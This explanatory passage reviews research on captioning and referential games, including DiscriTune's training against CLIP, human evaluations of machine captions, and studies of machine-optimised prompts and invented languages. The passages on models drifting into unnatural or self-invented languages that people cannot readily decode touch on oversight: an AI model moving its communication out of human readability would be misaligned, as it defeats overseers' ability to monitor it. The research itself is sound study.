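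The closest newer experiment is by Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, saw ten invented flags and described one in up to five words of ordinary English. Fifteen people who read its descriptions chose the right flag 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better when reading its own descriptions, at 97%, but the average for four models was lower than the human score, at 80%.

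In another test, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) found that people could locate the right object from 75.2% of the descriptions written by Molmo, an openly available model. Here the target was one object in a photograph, so the model could see the alternatives, many of which would have been different kinds of object.

Both results show that newer models can write English that people can use, but both tasks were easier than ImageCoDe's. The models could see the alternatives to the target, and flags and separate objects are simpler to describe than the difference between two moments in a video. Neither study tested the machine on human-written messages for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether the 2022 gap would reappear with today's models on the original task.

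The answer matters for how researchers judge captions. *No Detail Left Behind*, by Gaur and colleagues, proposes a benchmark that scores a captioner by whether a machine can use its caption to pick the original image out of a group of very similar ones. A captioner could do well on such a benchmark with cues that only the machine can use. But in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) found that captions trained to help a retriever also helped people on one dataset.

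## Can training for a machine listener make captions clearer to people?

In 2023, Dessì and colleagues trained a captioner to help a retriever, and people found the right image more often with the retrained captions than with the original ones. This kind of training could easily have made the captions worse for people. The 2022 experiment had left open the possibility that ClipCap's sentences already carried cues that only CLIP could use, and rewarding CLIP's success might have encouraged more of them.

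Their method, DiscriTune, is a referential game in which only the sender learns. A captioner that already writes English describes the target image in a sentence. CLIP then tries to identify the target among 100 images, the other 99 chosen at random. The team kept CLIP frozen and trained only the parts of the captioner, ClipCap, that produce language: the mapping network and GPT-2. The training needs images but no human captions, because the captioner's only feedback is how well CLIP identifies the target.

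### Rewarding captions that single out an image

The training program converts CLIP's match scores into probabilities and rewards the captioner with the logarithm of the target's probability:

reward = log( exp(s_target) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

Here sⱼ is the score of candidate j, and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose the target scores 3 and two other candidates score 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the target's probability is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67. A caption that raises the target's score to 4 without changing the others raises that probability to 0.84. The reward rises from −0.41 to −0.17, where 0 would be perfect. A caption that raises all three scores by 1 doesn't change the reward, because the probability stays at 0.67.

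Comparing the target with the other images added little. In a trial on Flickr photographs, CLIP found 86.2% of targets when the captioner was trained with this reward, and 85.2% when it was rewarded for matching the target alone. A caption that describes the target well usually rules out 99 random images too.

The captioner has to choose whole words, so the program can't trace CLIP's error back through the sentence. The 2021 agents got round this by blending symbols during training. DiscriTune instead uses a trial-and-error method called REINFORCE. After each caption, the program compares the reward with a running average of earlier rewards, then adjusts the captioner's weights to make that caption more likely if it beat the average and less likely if it fell short. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero. Without the average, every adjustment would make the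 latest caption less likely, however good it was. In another trial, CLIP's accuracy was 97.8% with the running average and 34.3% without it.

### Testing the captions on people

The main test used Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million web images. Its human captions are alt-text, the short text that websites attach to images for people who can't see them. A ClipCap model trained on this collection had the following results.

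| Captions | CLIP, 100 random images | People, 10 similar images |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap before retraining | 82.5% | 36.2% |
| Alt-text | 81.6% | 42.8% |
| ClipCap after retraining | 94.4% | 47.6% |

People's improvement is more interesting than CLIP's, which is unsurprising because CLIP had supplied the rewards. The team built 500 sets of ten images, choosing distractors that CLIP represents much like the target, and recruited participants on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a mixture of the three kinds of caption.

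People's accuracy rose by 11.4 points after retraining. Assuming one answer per caption, that is between three and four standard errors, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.8-point lead over alt-text is less certain. It is about one and a half standard errors on the same assumption, and Dessì and colleagues report no significance test for it.

Alt-text is also easy to improve on. It often makes sense only on its original web page, and Conceptual Captions replaced the names of people and places with general terms such as "tourist attraction". One image had the caption "digital art selected for the #", which ClipCap reproduced exactly before retraining. After retraining, ClipCap wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars", and the participant found the image.

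The retrained captions named more colours and visible things. Their most typical adjectives included "red", "green" and "blue", while those of the alt-text included "new", "other" and "musical". The retrained captions weren't always accurate. One wrongly described an avatar as a bird but also mentioned its pink nose, which helped the participant pick it out.

The experiment shows that a retrained captioner can write captions that work at least about as well as poor human ones, but not that it can beat a person who is trying to help someone find the picture. In the 2022 experiment, where the human writers had seen the distractors, their captions led people to the right frame 54.3% of the time.

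Retraining seems to have undone patterns that ClipCap had learned from alt-text. Its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, fell from 87 to 55 against alt-text. But it rose from 37 to 53 against the ordinary human descriptions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that this version of ClipCap had not trained on. If ClipCap had been developing a private code, both scores should have fallen.

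### Why people scored higher than in 2022

Before any retraining, people using ClipCap's captions found the right image 12.8% of the time in 2022 and 36.2% in 2023, so the gap must come from differences between the tests.

The distractors probably account for most of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, they were all frames from the same video scene. In 2023, they were similar but separate pictures, and the team excluded images too close to the target because these were often near duplicates, such as successive video frames. A vague caption can distinguish two beach photographs if only one has children in it, but it can't distinguish two frames taken a moment apart.

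The 2022 captioner had also learned from COCO, while the 2023 one had learned from alt-text. This difference is unlikely to explain why people did worse in 2022, because COCO's plain descriptions should suit people better. Dessì and colleagues also selected the 2022 sets, unlike the 2023 ones, partly by whether CLIP succeeded, but this probably didn't lower people's score.

The improvement in 2023 therefore doesn't overturn the 2022 result. The most direct test would be to give people retrained captions for ImageCoDe's near-identical frames, but the team tested those captions only with CLIP. CLIP's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 36.2% with the captioner trained on alt-text, and from 28.7% to 34.0% with the one trained on COCO. We don't know whether people's accuracy would also have improved.

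### A captioner with its own vision network

Dessì and colleagues repeated the training with BLIP, a captioner that has its own vision network instead of CLIP's encoder. CLIP was still the retriever, and its accuracy with BLIP's captions rose on all four collections the team tested, for example from 75.1% to 80.8% on Flickr. The team concludes that the gains can't be due simply to using CLIP in both the captioner and the retriever.

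That conclusion holds for machine retrieval, but BLIP could still have learned CLIP's quirks, because CLIP gave the rewards. The team did not test BLIP's captions on people. The wording of BLIP's captions did move slightly closer to that of human captions on Flickr, which is mild evidence that the gains came from better description.

The result also doesn't rule out a shared encoder as part of the explanation for the 2022 finding, which involved no retraining. The ImageCoDe scores are more useful for judging that, but they seem to cover the whole dataset, including its still photographs, so they are not directly comparable with the 2022 scores on video frames.

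| Captions given to CLIP | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, trained on COCO | 28.7% | 34.0% |
| BLIP, trained on COCO | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Human | 22.3% | – |

BLIP's captions led CLIP to the target far more often than the 10% expected by chance, so a captioner doesn't need CLIP's encoder to write something that CLIP can use. But BLIP's advantage over human captions was only 1.7 points, compared with 6.4 for ClipCap, and BLIP gained almost nothing from retraining here. We would expect both differences if a shared encoder helps to pass on fine detail, but they could have other causes. BLIP differs from ClipCap in many ways, and the team retrained it with about 1,200 adjustments, compared with about 24,000 for the COCO version of ClipCap.

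The 2023 study also reports CLIP's performance with ordinary human descriptions, which the 2022 study did not. On all six collections, CLIP was better at finding a picture among 100 random ones with human captions than with those of the COCO-trained ClipCap (88.7% versus 65.9% on Flickr). So CLIP does not generally do better with machine-written English, which supports the view that the style of ImageCoDe's descriptions was to blame for the 2022 result.

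### What kept the captions readable

Dessì and colleagues saw no repetition or broken grammar after retraining, which they attributed to starting with captioners that already wrote fluently. Readers have to infer the rest of the explanation from the training setup.

Training changed the captioner only slightly. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 0.0000001, and the training went through Conceptual Captions only twice. The captioner also chose the word to which it gave the highest probability at each step, so it was unlikely to come across an odd phrase that happened to work well for CLIP.

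CLIP had learned from text that people wrote, so the word "red" should usually raise its score for things that people would call red. CLIP was also frozen, so it could not adapt to a captioner that started using "red" for dogs, and that captioner would lose reward. The 2021 agents, by contrast, could settle on any meaning for a symbol because both were learning.

Random distractors probably helped too, because naming what is visible is enough to distinguish a beach from a bus. When the team replaced ten of the 99 random distractors with similar images, the COCO-trained captioner's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 105 to 99, and CLIP's accuracy on Conceptual Captions fell from 83.6% to 82.0%. The team suspects that training with harder distractors can make a captioner overfit to the quirks of one retriever, and suggests alternating between several.

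Messages can become unreadable even when the frozen model reading them learned from human text, as Baroni's later work on language models shows. In these studies, a program searches for a short prompt that makes a frozen model produce a particular answer, and the prompt doesn't have to be in English. The results look like jumbles of words, code and punctuation. Yet Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found in *Unnatural language processing* that these prompts drew correct answers from two models more often than prompts written by people. The machine-made prompts also activated different units inside the models than the human ones did, even when the answers were similar. This makes DiscriTune's fluent starting point and small adjustments look more important than CLIP's training on human text.

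The jumbled prompts are easier to understand than they look. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found that some pieces have no effect on the model's reply, while others are keywords loosely related to it. The last piece matters most and often leads naturally into the reply. The four researchers, including Baroni, also marked which pieces seemed important, and these tended to be the ones that were hard to replace without changing the reply.

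They could see the model's reply when they did this. Experts who study the prompts afterwards can therefore partly interpret them, but the exercise doesn't show whether someone who saw only the prompt could predict what the model would do. The same limit applies to the researchers' descriptions of the 2021 symbols.

Kervadec, Baroni and colleagues conclude from the earlier of the two studies that it "might be pointless to insist" that language models communicate with each other in natural language, since they may share information more efficiently in other ways. But they add that where people need to decode the messages, for example for safety, developers must take care to stop models from drifting into unnatural language. Baroni still studies how language models react to inputs unlike their training data, according to his ICREA profile, *Marco Baroni*.

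### Asking a model to invent a language

Newer models can produce unusual messages when asked, without any training or search. In the flag experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, GPT-4o described flags in ordinary English in one condition. In another, it made up a concise language for the ten images on display and described a flag with a single word of it. Neither the human readers nor the model readers had learned the invented language.

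| Who looked for the flag | Five ordinary words | One word in an invented language |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |

People still did about as well as the average model with words they had never seen, and far better than the 10% expected by chance. This is probably because the models built many of their words from English parts. In a similar game with real flags, GPT-4o coined "Stripecross" for a diagonal black stripe across a red background, a word whose meaning an English speaker has a fair chance of guessing.

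GPT-4o was much better than people at reading its own words, which the average does not show. It may simply be better at the task, since it also led by 12 points with ordinary English, but its lead grew to 28 points with its own words. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that a model may also be better at decoding messages from a sender with a similar design. If so, the advantage would resemble the one that a shared encoder may have given ClipCap and CLIP.

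The invented messages were also shorter, at one word instead of five, and nobody tested people on single words of ordinary English. We therefore can't tell how much of the 42-point drop came from the strange vocabulary and how much from the shorter length. Models newer than GPT-4o might invent words that are easier or harder for people to guess.
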